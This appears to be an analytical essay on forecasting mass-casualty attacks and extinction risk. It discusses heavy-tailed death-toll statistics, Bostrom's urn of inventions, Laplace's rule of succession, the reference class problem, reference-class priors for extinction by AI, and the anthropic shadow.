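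Another objection, from a commenter on Hanson's post, was that nuclear weapons may have cost a fortune to develop and maintain, but thieves don't pay for that. The commenter also claimed, without giving evidence, that large numbers of them stood completely unguarded in eastern Europe after the Soviet collapse. The argument holds without that claim, because development cost limits only those who have to develop the weapon. Anyone else just has to get hold of one. The difficulty of doing so depends on guards, locks and corrupt officials, and it can fall sharply in a bad year while the weapon's official cost stays the same.

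### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is a test of both of Kelly's causes because it had money, helpers and the wish to kill on a huge scale. In the early 1990s it had tens of thousands of followers, including trained scientists, and about as much wealth as a large company. It worked on biological weapons for several years, but investigators have not linked any confirmed deaths to them. It then turned to chemical weapons. Its attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 injured thousands of people and killed 14, one of whom died in 2020. Five men released the agent and five others drove them, so the attack killed 1.4 people for each person who carried it out. The Daegu arsonist, with no organisation and almost no money, killed nearly fourteen times as many people on another subway as Aum killed in Tokyo.

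Aum is good evidence for Kelly's first cause. The cult could pay for equipment and recruit graduates, but it could not easily use them to make a weapon that worked as intended. Governments had made such weapons, but they had far more people and time and no need to hide.

The Tokyo subway attack is poor evidence for Kelly's second cause, resistance from accomplices. Many cult members took part in the weapons work, the cult had carried out a deadly chemical attack in the city of Matsumoto nine months earlier, and the police did not raid its main compound until two days after the subway attack. Accomplices did not resist enough to stop it. One cult cannot show how often accomplices do stop a plot, and the record of killings must understate resistance because it leaves out plots that collapsed when somebody talked. But in this case, where a group came closest to what Kelly says cannot happen,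 technical failure saved far more lives than reluctant accomplices did. A forecaster who relies on Kelly's ceiling is therefore relying mostly on mass killing remaining technically difficult.

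## Estimating large attacks from past attacks and wars

Aum's failure is a single case, which isn't enough to estimate a probability. Statisticians have tried to use the whole record of attacks and wars instead, estimating how often very large events should occur from the many small ones. They mostly count only deaths, ignoring which weapon the attackers used and how many people helped.

### Heavy tails

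Death tolls don't cluster around an average the way adult heights do, and nobody is twice as tall as the average adult. To show the difference, Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines that American heights kept their real average of about 1.7 metres but followed the kind of distribution that fits wars. Some 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall, nearly 60,000 would be as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone measuring these people in random order would find long runs of short people and then a giant who raised the average of the measurements so far.

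Such a distribution has a heavy tail. In its simplest form, a power law, the chance that an event kills at least *x* people is

P(*X* ≥ *x*) = (*m* / *x*)^a, for *x* ≥ *m*

where *m* is the size at which the pattern begins and *a* is the tail exponent. With an exponent of 1, events ten times as large are ten times as rare. With an exponent of 2, they are a hundred times as rare, so a lower exponent means a heavier tail. If the exponent is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean, and the average of past events keeps jumping as new records arrive. Clauset and others usually report the exponent of the probability density, which is one higher than the tail exponent.

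### The chance of an attack like 11 September

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked how surprising the attacks of 11 September 2001 were. Their main database lists 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks around the world from 1968 to 2007. It records 2,749 deaths in New York, more than five times as many as in the next largest attack, the 2007 truck bombings at Sinjar, Iraq, which killed about 500.

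For attacks that killed at least ten people, a power law with a tail exponent of 1.4 fits the death tolls well. There were 994 such attacks, and these two numbers are enough for a rough estimate. The chance that any one attack kills 2,749 or more people is (10 / 2,749)^1.4, or about 1 in 2,600. Over 994 attacks, the expected number that large is 0.38, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^−0.38, or 32 per cent.

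The full method also allows for uncertainty about the exponent. Clauset and Woodard removed the New York attack and drew a new data set of the same size at random from the remaining attacks, with repeats allowed. They then fitted the curve again and calculated the chance. They did this 10,000 times and averaged the results. They also tried two other curves, the log-normal and the stretched exponential, which fit about as well although their tails eventually fall faster than any power law.

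| Curve | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law from 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, starting point estimated each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

Clauset and Woodard conclude that an attack of this size was not a statistical outlier. The attack is therefore weaker evidence for Schneier's view, since a record-breaking attack can occur even if small groups are not becoming more lethal.

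Their headline range of 11 to 35 per cent is narrower than their own checks justify. Using a second database with a broader definition of terrorism, they estimated 53 per cent, with an interval from 12 to 85. Fitting a separate tail to each type of weapon gave 56 per cent. For attacks in rich countries, the estimate was 3 or 23 per cent, depending on where the tail began.

Other statisticians also doubted the intervals. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, tested the method on artificial death tolls for which they knew the true probability. In four of six set-ups, the 90 per cent intervals contained that probability about 90 per cent of the time. In the other two, they contained it only 64 and 71 per cent of the time. Schoenberg (2013), in a separate discussion with the same title, suggested a curve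 that seismologists use for earthquakes, which follows a power law up to a point and then falls much faster. Under that curve, 11 September might be an outlier after all. He also noted that Clauset and Woodard had not shown the attacks to be independent, and he expected them to cluster somewhat as earthquakes do.

In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard replied that more flexible curves are more likely to fit noise. They preferred the power law partly because it was the only curve with a published explanation of how terrorism could produce it. But they accepted that there is no clear statistical way to choose between curves that fit the data but give different estimates for large events.

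They also forecast the chance of another attack as large as the one on New York between 2012 and 2021. Depending on the curve, it was 19 to 46 per cent if deadly attacks continued at about 2,000 a year, 4 to 12 per cent at 400 a year, and 64 to 94 per cent at 10,000 a year. No such attack occurred, by the usual counts. This is a weak test of the method, because that was the more likely outcome under the first two scenarios.

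### Wars and the long peace

Death tolls from wars have a heavier tail than those from terrorist attacks. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 wars and mass killings since AD 1 with more than 3,000 deaths each. Above 25,000 deaths, they found a tail exponent of about 0.67. Far out in the tail, this exponent means that a 1,000-fold increase in deaths makes a war only about 100 times as rare.

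An exponent below 1 implies an infinite average, which is impossible because no war can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb therefore scaled each death toll to the population of 2015 and replaced the result, *Y*, with

*Z* = *L* − *H* × log((*H* − *Y*) / (*H* − *L*))

where *L* is the smallest toll they included, 145,000, and *H* is the world population of 7.2 billion. The formula leaves ordinary tolls almost unchanged but stretches those close to *H* towards infinity. They fitted a tail to *Z* and converted it back, which gave an average of 36.9 million deaths. The wars in their data averaged 17.7 million. The simple average is too low because history has not yet included the largest wars that the fitted distribution allows.

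The underlying death counts are unreliable. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China run from 8 million to 36 million deaths, and Cirillo and Taleb think the middle figure of 13 million could be ten times too high. They therefore fitted the tail to 100,000 resampled versions of the data. The exponent stayed below 1 in more than 99.5% of them, so the heavy tail does not depend on a few doubtful numbers.

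Cirillo and Taleb were disputing the claim, popularized by Steven Pinker, that war has declined since 1945. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths came 93 years apart on average, so they regard sixty years without one as weak evidence of change. If such wars arrive at random at that rate, a given sixty-year period has a 52 per cent chance of containing none. However, the 93-year average covers two thousand years, and 504 of the 565 conflicts date from after 1500. Historians missed many early wars, and populations were smaller, so there were fewer people to kill. The typical gap in modern times is probably shorter, which would make the absence of such wars since the 1950s more surprising. Cirillo and Taleb also tested the period after 1500 separately and found no trend in the number of large conflicts. Taleb repeats the conclusion that the risk has not fallen in *Statistical Consequences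 of Fat Tails* (2020).

Clauset reached a similar result with better data, covering 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He simulated histories in which the chance of war never changes and each war's size is drawn at random from the recorded sizes. About 62 per cent of the simulated histories contained a peace at least as long and as quiet as the one after 1940. The real peace would have to last roughly another hundred years to be statistically distinguishable from luck. Data too weak to show a fall in the danger of large wars could also fail to show a moderate rise, so sceptics of a decline cannot conclude that the danger has stayed the same.

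In *Fooled by Belligerence*, Pinker replied that his book already had 21 pages on historians who read too much into trends in war, and a dozen more on heavy tails. He had never promised that peace would last, and in a 2012 post he listed events that could end it, including an ageing Putin taking over a former Soviet republic or two. Both sides accept that wars have heavy tails. Pinker thinks that trade, democracy and international institutions have made war less likely. Cirillo and Taleb grant that someone may produce a convincing theory of this kind but deny that the death tolls can confirm it. Their statistical argument is stronger, since an observer in 1913 could have made much the same case about the century since Napoleon's defeat.

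In a 2018 talk on war between great powers, Brian Tse said that many people believe nuclear weapons changed the process that produces wars. If they are right, the wars before 1945 in these data are a doubtful guide to how often large wars happen now, whether the weapons made such wars more or less likely.

### From thousands of deaths to millions

If an attack kills at least 3,000 people, the chance that it kills at least 3 million under a power law with exponent a is (3,000 / 3,000,000)^a, or 1 / 1,000^a. The starting point of the tail cancels out, so for these two death tolls the chance depends only on a.

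| Tail exponent | Where it comes from | Chance of at least 3 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | International attacks before 1998 | 1 in 575 |
| 1.0 | Round figure for illustration | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1.4 | Clauset and Woodard's main database | 1 in 16,000 |
| 1.8 | Round figure for illustration | 1 in 250,000 |
| 1.91 | Clauset and Woodard's second database | 1 in 540,000 |

The rough calculation above suggests that attacks on the scale of 11 September happen about once a century. If that rate holds, the chance over thirty years of an attack that kills 3 million people is about 1 in 3,500 with an exponent of 1.0 and about 1 in 900,000 with an exponent of 1.8. A government might reasonably spend heavily to reduce the higher risk and almost ignore the lower one. The gap is wider for larger attacks. At 1.2 billion deaths, Bostrom's threshold for devastation, the two probabilities differ by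 a factor of about 30,000.

More data of the same kind would narrow the range of exponents but would not solve the problem, because the exponent depends mainly on common attacks. On the fitted curve with an exponent of 1.4, half of the attacks that kill at least ten people kill about 16 or fewer, and 96 per cent kill fewer than 100. Forecasting 3 million deaths requires assuming that the pattern among these attacks continues for another four or five powers of ten.

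The data on past attacks don't guarantee that the same curve holds for much larger ones. If the extra decline in the earthquake curve that Schoenberg proposed sets in at around 10,000 deaths, the power law is multiplied by e^−(*x* − 10)/10,000. This lowers the expected number of attacks with at least 500 deaths by 5 per cent, which nobody could detect in a few thousand attacks, but it lowers the chance of 3 million deaths by a factor of about 10^130. Two curves can therefore be indistinguishable over the whole range of past attacks even though one allows a much larger attack and the other practically rules it out. Curves with a heavier tail at the far end would fit past attacks equally well.

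### Tabarrok's argument from stability

Hanson asked for evidence of a trend in what small groups can do. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok, responding to predictions that AI will favour attackers, examined whether technology has had any lasting effect on how much harm conflict causes. His main evidence is the rate of war deaths per head of world population from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies greatly from year to year but has almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and air strikes.

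Tabarrok makes the same argument about computers and biology. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, so criminals carry more computing power in their pockets than the largest companies once owned, yet cyberattacks have not destroyed a large share of the internet's economy. Sequencing a human genome became about a million times cheaper, and biological attacks did not become noticeably more frequent or more damaging. He tentatively explains this by arguing that every attacker is also a defender. An invader has to hold the land it captures, and hackers have to protect their own computers, so a technology that makes attack easier does not give either side a lasting advantage. He admits there may be a threshold ahead but thinks people who expect one have to provide the evidence.

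His critics object that deaths do not measure the balance between attack and defence, an objection that also applied to Kelly's flat death tolls. Machine guns and barbed wire favoured defenders in the First World War, which led to a long war with enormous losses. Cannon made castles obsolete, but a graph of death rates does not show this important shift towards attack. Armies also adapted to better weapons by spreading out. In addition, the rate is per head, and world population has grown roughly eighteenfold since the late Middle Ages, so a constant rate means that the number of dead has grown in proportion.

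One critic argued that at least the worst wars had become worse. The graph shows no conflicts that killed more than 100 in every 100,000 people before 1600, but several per century afterwards. Another writer pointed out that each century's highest death rate rose three times and fell twice from the fifteenth century to the twentieth, and that heavy-tailed events can easily produce such a pattern without any trend. The critic replied that this had changed his mind significantly.

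The gene-sequencing example is weaker than the long record of war. Sequencing reads DNA, and making it cheaper removes only one of the obstacles an attacker faces. Biological attacks are also too rare for a change in their frequency to be visible. If deadly attacks had happened on average once every twenty years and then became twice as common, there would still be a 14 per cent chance of none in a twenty-year period.

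Tabarrok's explanation also applies better to states than to small groups. A government that invents a weapon has to worry that its enemies will copy it, but people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, who would accept their own destruction, have much less to defend. Stable death rates in war are therefore reasonable evidence that new weapons do not automatically make wars deadlier, but only indirect evidence about catastrophes caused by a single action.

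### Rates of catastrophe and extinction

Forecasters can avoid some of these difficulties by counting catastrophes of every kind. Jacob Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour. It found seventeen events that each killed at least 1 per cent of humanity in less than a decade: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. Eleven happened after 1500, a rate of about 2 per cent a year.

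Death tolls above 1 per cent of humanity roughly followed a power law with a tail exponent of 1, so an event that kills 10 per cent should occur at a rate of about 0.2 per cent a year. Steinhardt calculates a 5 per cent chance of one within 25 years. At that rate, only one such event would occur in five centuries, so the estimate depends mostly on the fitted line. He found that smaller catastrophes did not follow the line. Events that kill at least 0.1 per cent of humanity should have occurred at a rate of 20 per cent a year but appeared in the records at only 8 per cent, perhaps because historians missed some or because the true curve is not a power law.

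No small group deliberately caused any of the seventeen catastrophes. Steinhardt adds that none of the many technologies people have developed has directly caused a catastrophe by his definition, so a new technology alone is not enough reason to estimate the risk far above the base rate. He recommends asking whether the technology shares features with past causes, such as self-replication, and gives engineered pathogens as an example.

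One forum estimate, based on annual combatant deaths from 1816 to 2014, puts the chance that war causes human extinction at 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year, or about once in 16 trillion years. Extending Steinhardt's line from 10 per cent of humanity to everybody gives 0.02 per cent a year, about 3 billion times as much. Steinhardt also includes famines and epidemics, but counting only his wars would reduce the gap by a factor of three or four at most.

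Most of the gap comes from the assumed shape of the tail. If wars that kill 1 per cent of humanity occur once a century, a tail exponent of 0.67 puts extinction by war at about 1 in 2,200 a year. To reach the lower forum estimate from the same starting point, the exponent must average about 5.6 over the last two powers of ten. Cirillo and Taleb's transformation would give exactly zero, because it maps the death of everybody to infinity. None of these estimates is based on observed wars anywhere near the size of an extinction, and nobody would have survived an extinction to record it. The two highest estimates are the least believable. The exponent of 0.67 implies an extinction by war about every 2,200 years, and Steinhardt's line implies an extinction of some kind every 5,000 years. Both rates are hard to reconcile with our species having survived for about 300,000 years.

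Very small probability estimates are especially unreliable because the chance that the model is wrong can easily outweigh the probability it produces. Suppose a forecaster is 99 per cent sure of the model behind the forum estimate and thinks that, if it is wrong, the true risk is 1 in 100,000 a year. The combined risk is then about 1 in 10 million a year, more than a million times the model's figure. The estimate's author warned that it could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Steinhardt's estimate of 2 per cent a year is much more reliable because it is based on a count of eleven events and requires no extrapolation.

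### Old tails and new means of attack

Some evidence suggests that a tail fitted to death tolls from old methods of attack can predict the harm from a new one. Before 2001, no terrorists had killed thousands of people by crashing airliners into buildings. Yet Clauset and Woodard estimated a 48 per cent chance of an international attack as deadly as September 11 within the forty years they studied, using only the attacks before 1998, nearly all of them international. Terrorists had kept changing their methods throughout the period, so the death tolls already reflected an ordinary amount of innovation.

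But the New York attack was about five times as deadly as the next largest in the data, while an attack that killed 3 million people would be 6,000 times as deadly as that next largest one. Bombs, fires and guns kill people who are in or near one place, which limits the toll, as it does for lone attackers. A disease that spreads from person to person has no such limit, and its death toll would be more like those of Steinhardt's epidemics than of past bombings. Clauset and Woodard fit a separate tail to chemical and biological attacks and estimated a 2.3 per cent chance of one as deadly as New York over the forty years. That estimate is based on the few such attacks that had happened, so it reflects the agents and skills that those attackers had.

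A new weapon could make the extrapolation irrelevant even if attackers used it very rarely. On the power law with an exponent of 1.4, about one deadly attack in 600 million kills 3 million people. If one deadly attack in a million used a weapon that always killed that many, such an attack would be about 600 times as likely as the power law implies. A database of 13,274 attacks would have had a 1.3 per cent chance of containing one. To estimate how often attackers would use such a weapon, a forecaster has to know how hard it is to obtain and how many people want it, which the death tolls of car bombs and shootings don't show.

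## What a record without a catastrophe shows

Past attacks are a poor guide to weapons that nobody has invented yet. A forecaster can instead count how many past inventions turned out to be catastrophic. Bostrom pictures human creativity as pulling balls out of an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or have both good and bad effects. A black ball is a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People have drawn many balls, mostly white and none black. They can't put a ball back, because nobody can un-invent a technology.

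Bostrom attributes this record to luck rather than to careful or wise policy. But the urn may hold few black balls, or none. The chance of drawing a thousand balls without a black one would be about 1 in 23,000 if one in a hundred were black, and 37 per cent if one in a thousand were. The more inventions people have made, the less plausible luck becomes as an explanation, unless black balls are rare.

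### The rule of succession

Laplace's rule of succession turns a record like this into a forecast. Suppose a forecaster knows nothing about the urn and treats every proportion of black balls, from none to all, as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. If the proportion is *p*, the chance of *n* draws without a black ball is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The average of this over all values of *p* is 1/(*n* + 1), and for *n* + 1 draws it is 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing the second average by the first gives the chance that the next ball is not black, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The chance that it is black is therefore

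P(next ball is black) = 1/(*n* + 2)

A forecaster who counts ten revolutions in weaponry puts the chance that the next one is a black ball at 1/12, or 8.3 per cent. One who counts a thousand inventions puts it at 1/1,002, or 0.1 per cent. The first figure is more than eighty times the second, but it covers a longer stretch of the future, because a revolution in weaponry is a much bigger step than a single invention. We can compare the two forecasts by using the chance of at least one black ball in the next *m* draws, which is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1) after *n* draws without one. That chance is 10/21, or 48 per cent, for ten more revolutions and 1,000/2,001, or 50 per cent, for a thousand more inventions.

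Both forecasters therefore give about an even chance that a black ball will turn up by the time the total number of inventions doubles. The length of the record barely affects this estimate. It depends mostly on the uniform prior, and other priors give quite different results.

| Assumption before the first draw | Next draw after 10 | Next draw after 1,000 | Next 10 after 10 | Next 1,000 after 1,000 |
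|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every proportion is equally likely | 8.3% | 0.1% | 48% | 50% |
| Jeffreys prior, with more weight on proportions near 0 and 100 per cent | 4.5% | 0.05% | 29% | 29% |
| Even chance of no black balls; otherwise every proportion is equally likely | 0.7% | 0.0001% | 4% | 0.05% |

The first two priors give zero probability to an urn with no black balls. A forecaster who uses either one assumes Bostrom's hypothesis and can only estimate when a black ball will appear. The third prior starts with a 50 per cent chance that the urn has none. Ten draws without a black ball reduce the chance that it contains any to 8.3 per cent, and a thousand reduce it to 0.1 per cent.

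This apparent refutation of Bostrom depends on the third prior, which makes his hypothesis too easy to refute. It assumes that if there are any black balls, they make up half the urn on average, and a thousand clean draws easily rule that out. The same draws are weak evidence against an urn in which one ball in 10,000 is black. A forecaster who gave such an urn a 50 per cent chance before the draws would still give it 47.5 per cent afterwards. The record is good evidence that black balls are not common, but Bostrom's hypothesis would be true if the urn held even one.

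Laplace knew that his rule was for people with no other information. He applied it to 5,000 years of sunrises and got odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day. He added that anyone who understood why the sun rises would be far more confident.

### Whether later inventions resemble earlier ones

The rule also assumes that the order of the draws makes no difference, so that the next ball is no more likely to be black than the first was. But inventions do not come in random order. For most of history, weapon makers could use only muscle, wind, fire and, later, chemical explosives. If a forecaster thinks that only the last hundred of the thousand inventions came from the kind of science that inventors use today, and counts only those, the chance that the next ball is black rises from 0.1 to about 1 per cent. A forecaster who thinks that modern regulators catch dangerous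 inventions early could argue for a lower figure than the rule gives.

A forecast for a fixed period also depends on the pace of invention, and a change of pace can matter much more than the choice of what to count. HERO's 18 major advances in lethality between 359 BC and 1945 come to about 0.23 every thirty years. At that pace, the formula gives a 1.2 per cent chance of a black ball in the next thirty years. A thousand inventions spread evenly over the same centuries would come to 13 every thirty years, for a chance of 1.3 per cent. The two results are close because, in both cases, the next thirty years would add the same small share to the earlier total. If the next thirty years brought 100 inventions instead of 13, the chance would be 9 per cent. If they brought a thousand, it would be 50 per cent.

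Whether an invention is a black ball can also depend on whom it affects and when. Bostrom says that the European inventions behind ocean travel and conquest could count as a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, although they did not destroy Europe. In his easy-nukes scenario, the vulnerability begins when somebody discovers a simple way to make a nuclear bomb, and ends if people find an affordable defence or lose the ability to make the bomb. A grey ball could also turn black decades after its invention, as the technology becomes cheaper and easier to use. A forecaster who counts every recent invention as safe is assuming that none of them will become more dangerous.

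### The reference class problem

Deciding what counts as a draw raises an old problem in the philosophy of probability. To find the probability of a single future event, we must first put it in a suitable class. But the event belongs to many classes, and the frequency of the outcome differs among them, so different classes give different probabilities. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach made this point in 1949, in a passage that *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) quotes.

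For example, no small group has ever killed a million people in one attack. If we treat each year as one trial, the rule of succession gives these chances of at least one such attack in the next thirty years.

| Years counted | A reason for counting them | Chance in the next thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| The past 2,000 years | Some people have always wanted to kill on a large scale | 1.5% |
| The past 150 years | Attackers have had high explosives and crowded modern buildings | 17% |
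| The years since 1945 | States have had weapons that can kill a million people at once | 27% |

Every row has zero attacks. The rows differ only in their starting date, and there is a sensible reason for each one. The uniform prior raises all the percentages, so they are not serious forecasts, but the eighteenfold range comes entirely from the choice of reference class.

The philosopher Alan Hájek argues that versions of this problem affect the other main accounts of probability as well as the view that probabilities are frequencies, at least when those other accounts are informative enough to guide decisions. His partial solution is to treat every probability as conditional. On this view, "1.5 per cent, given the past 2,000 years" and "27 per cent, given the years since 1945" do not contradict each other, just as a person's risk of dying this year can be one number given their age and another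 given their job. Hájek concedes that this leaves open the practical question of which number to act on, and a government still has to choose one.

### Events that may have no usable class

Some writers think that certain events have no suitable reference class. In a 2005 exchange on a futurist mailing list, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that there was no outside view of when AI would arrive. He thought the method needed past cases that were nearly independent and came from the same process. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, replied that useful comparisons often get by with much less. For supposedly unique events, he proposed using all past predictions of something that the forecaster said was unlike anything before. Researchers could count how many came true and how long they took. The response in the thread was that if the class isn't obvious, nobody can make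 one up and call the result an outside view.

The argument resumed on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning that Yudkowsky founded. In *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* (2009), the user taw asked how far to trust climate scientists, who fit several reference classes. Taw judged that mainstream scientists are probably right, scientists in a highly politicized field are much less reliable, and predictors of doom are almost certainly wrong. Taw saw no clear rule for choosing among these classes and suspected that a determined person could find a class to support any conclusion. The difficulty disappears only if people agree on the class in advance, as they can when they forecast the cost of public works.

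Taw nevertheless dismissed predictions of a "singularity", a sudden transformation of the world by self-improving AI, on the grounds that beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, had a success rate of zero. Yudkowsky replied in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, calling such disputes "reference class tennis". Hanson's reference class was the four great accelerations of growth, which began with animal brains, human beings, farming and industry, and it led him to expect an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to play, his own class would contain the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and he would conclude from it that people who expect things to go on much as before are badly wrong. Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that it resembled their reference class.

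His more useful point is that the outside view got its reputation from experiments in which the past cases were numerous and as similar to the new case as to one another. In one, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which was also when they said they usually finished. Predicting the next essay is like drawing another ball "from the same barrel". The method's success with essays is no evidence that it works when a forecaster has four cases spread over hundreds of millions of years.

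In the comments, Hanson denied trying to end the discussion. He saw the inside and outside views as two ends of a continuum, and thought the key question was how well grounded a forecaster's categories are. When there is no set of similar past cases to draw from, Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes and make only weak, vague predictions. On taw's earlier post, one commenter asked for evidence that this kind of reasoning does better than chance, and another suggested compiling old forecasts to see which methods had worked.

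Yudkowsky's barrel is a good test for weapons. Under this test, the record is a good guide to a new case if that case resembles past cases as closely as they resemble one another. Another year of bombings and shootings passes, but a self-spreading biological weapon in the hands of a small group does not, because nobody has several past cases that are similar enough. Forecasters who reason from causes instead face a similar problem, since they have to choose which causes to include. *Multitudinous outside views* points out that it is often easy to see which reference class was right after the event, which does not help anyone who has to choose beforehand.

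### Ways to combine classes

A forecaster who finds several classes plausible can use all of them, but each way of combining them depends on an assumption about how they are related.

When two reference classes lead to different predictions, one method is to look at the cases that belong to both. A commenter on taw's post gave the example of meeting a bear. Most land mammals are not dangerous, but most carnivorous predators are. Another commenter recommended looking at carnivorous land mammals. This method assumes that the overlap contains enough cases, and for single-action catastrophes the cases soon run out. There have been thousands of attacks by small groups and a few with biological weapons, but none in which a small group released an agent capable of killing millions.

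Another suggestion was to start with prior odds and multiply them by a factor for each class. Two classes that each double the odds will together quadruple them only if the classes are independent. If both consist largely of the same cases, the second adds little, and the odds should only slightly more than double. The forecaster therefore has to estimate how much the classes overlap.

Averaging is simpler, but the type of average matters a lot when probabilities are small. If one class gives a 10 per cent chance of disaster and another gives 0.001 per cent, their arithmetic mean is 5 per cent. Their geometric mean, found by multiplying the two odds and taking the square root, is about 0.1 per cent. The arithmetic mean is correct if exactly one class is right and the forecaster thinks each is equally likely to be the right one. The geometric mean treats both as noisy measurements of the same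 risk, each as likely to be a hundred times too high as a hundred times too low. It is also unusable if any class gives zero, because the result is then zero whatever the others give.

The arithmetic mean is usually the better choice for planning, because even a small chance that the alarming class is right is a reason for precaution. But a single far-fetched class with a high estimate can determine the whole result, so the forecaster has to justify the weight given to that class.

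### Freitas-Groff's priors for AI

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff applied several of these steps to a risk with no direct precedent, human extinction caused by AI that surpasses people. He collected classes that others had used as analogies and calculated how often each led to extinction or a comparable failure. The results for a fifty-year period vary widely.

| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
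|---|---|---|
| Species wiped out by a newly capable species | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed to threaten extinction | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Serious defects in cars, drugs and food | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| Extrapolation from accidents with existing AI | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Known threats such as asteroids and engineered pathogens | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Weighted average of all classes | 3.75% | 0.03% |

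The two overall averages differ by a factor of more than a hundred, although both use the same classes. In his summary, Freitas-Groff puts the plausible priors for extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. In the fourth row, the geometric mean is higher than the arithmetic mean, which is impossible when both are calculated from the same numbers. This happens because he replaced the zeros with the next-lowest estimate only for the geometric mean.

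The first row shows how much the rate calculated from the same extinctions depends on how the class is defined. About half of large animal species died out soon after humans arrived, so the rate is 50 per cent if the class is "human beings". If the class is great apes, the average is 6.25 per cent per species, because there are eight species and Freitas-Groff knew of none besides humans that had caused extinctions. Among about 450 primate species, the average is 0.11 per cent.

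Freitas-Groff's class of earlier inventions is the closest to Bostrom's urn. He used the Jeffreys prior, which gives a chance of extinction of 1/(2 + 2*n*) after *n* threatening inventions without one. For extinction within ten years of an invention, he got 4.5 per cent when he counted broad categories, 0.5 per cent when he counted individual inventions, and 5.9 per cent when he estimated how many past technologies would have seemed threatening at the time. The formula gives these results when *n* is ten, about 91, and between seven and eight, respectively.

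Freitas-Groff also asked how high the true rate could be before a record without an extinction became very unlikely. With ten categories, a risk of 37 per cent per category would still leave a 1 per cent chance of no extinction. With 91 inventions, a risk of 4.9 per cent per invention would leave the same chance. These are weak limits, and he thinks that even the lower estimates should perhaps be treated as upper bounds, because they leave out everything else people know, including that humanity has existed for hundreds of thousands of years.

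He has a reasonable answer to the complaint about reference class tennis. Even if nobody can prove which class is right, listing the classes shows people which one they must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. Anyone who uses these figures to put the chance of extinction from AI well above a few per cent is relying mainly on what humans did to other species. This is useful to know, but the range of estimates is still too wide to settle any policy.

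### Catastrophes that leave no observers

All these estimates rely on records from a world in which people survived. If an earlier catastrophe had killed everybody, nobody would be here to compile statistics about it. This is an observation selection effect. In a 2010 paper with Sandberg and Bostrom, the astronomer Milan Ćirković called the missing part of the record the "anthropic shadow".

A simple calculation shows how it would work. Let *P* be the chance that a certain catastrophe happened during some past period, and *Q* the chance that humanity would have survived it. Among all the possible histories that end with people looking back, the share that contain the catastrophe is

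*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If *P* is 50 per cent and *Q* is 10 per cent, this share is about 9 per cent. Survivors who took it for the true risk would underestimate that risk by a factor of 5.5. If *Q* were zero, survivors would never find such a catastrophe in their past, however likely it had been. Ćirković and his colleagues wrote about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars.

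The philosopher Teruji Thomas is among the critics who deny that the shadow biases estimates of risk. A game of Russian roulette illustrates the main objection. A player picks one of two revolvers at random, knowing that one is empty and the other has five of its six chambers loaded. The player pulls the trigger three times, spinning the cylinder before each pull, and survives. A player with the loaded gun would survive only one game in 216, so the player should now be 99.5 per cent sure that the gun was empty. Every survivor remembers three harmless clicks, whichever gun they had, but survivors who bet that their gun was empty would still nearly always win. In the same way, humanity's long survival is evidence that the risk of extinction has been low.

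Defenders of the anthropic shadow can reply that the universe may contain a huge number of inhabited planets. Some civilizations would then survive even if the risk were high everywhere, and all of them would have records without a catastrophe. Whether our survival is evidence of low risk then depends on how we reason about being one observer among many. If it matters only that some survivors exist, we learn almost nothing from our survival. If it matters how many survivors each level of risk would leave, our survival is evidence of low risk, as it is for the roulette player. Philosophers have not settled which approach is right. For forecasting, the critics of the shadow have the stronger case, because ignoring our own survival means discarding relevant evidence.

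The dispute matters much less for disasters that most people would survive. At Bostrom's threshold for devastation, the share of people left to look back, *Q*, is 0.85, so survivors would underestimate the risk by a factor of at most 1/0.85, or about 1.18. The factor could approach ten if the collapse also shrank later generations, leaving only a tenth as many people to study history. An attack that killed a million people would leave more than 99.9 per cent of humanity to record it, so there is practically no bias, and the lack of any such attack by a small group is evidence about the risk. Freitas-Groff adds that threats such as nuclear war and engineered pathogens are too recent for survivorship bias to have distorted the record of them much.

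Taw made a related argument that survivorship can hide only disasters that kill everybody or do not happen at all, and that most disasters come in many sizes. If there were a serious chance of nuclear war destroying humanity, taw expected that limited nuclear wars would already be killing millions of people every couple of years. That goes too far, because deterrence could make nuclear war both rare and enormous. But the reasoning holds where small disasters normally accompany large ones. If attacks followed a power law with a tail exponent of 1, a thousand would kill at least a million people for every one that killed at least a billion, and people would have noticed them. Bostrom's "bio-doom" agent is the troubling exception, since its first use could kill billions with no smaller attacks beforehand.

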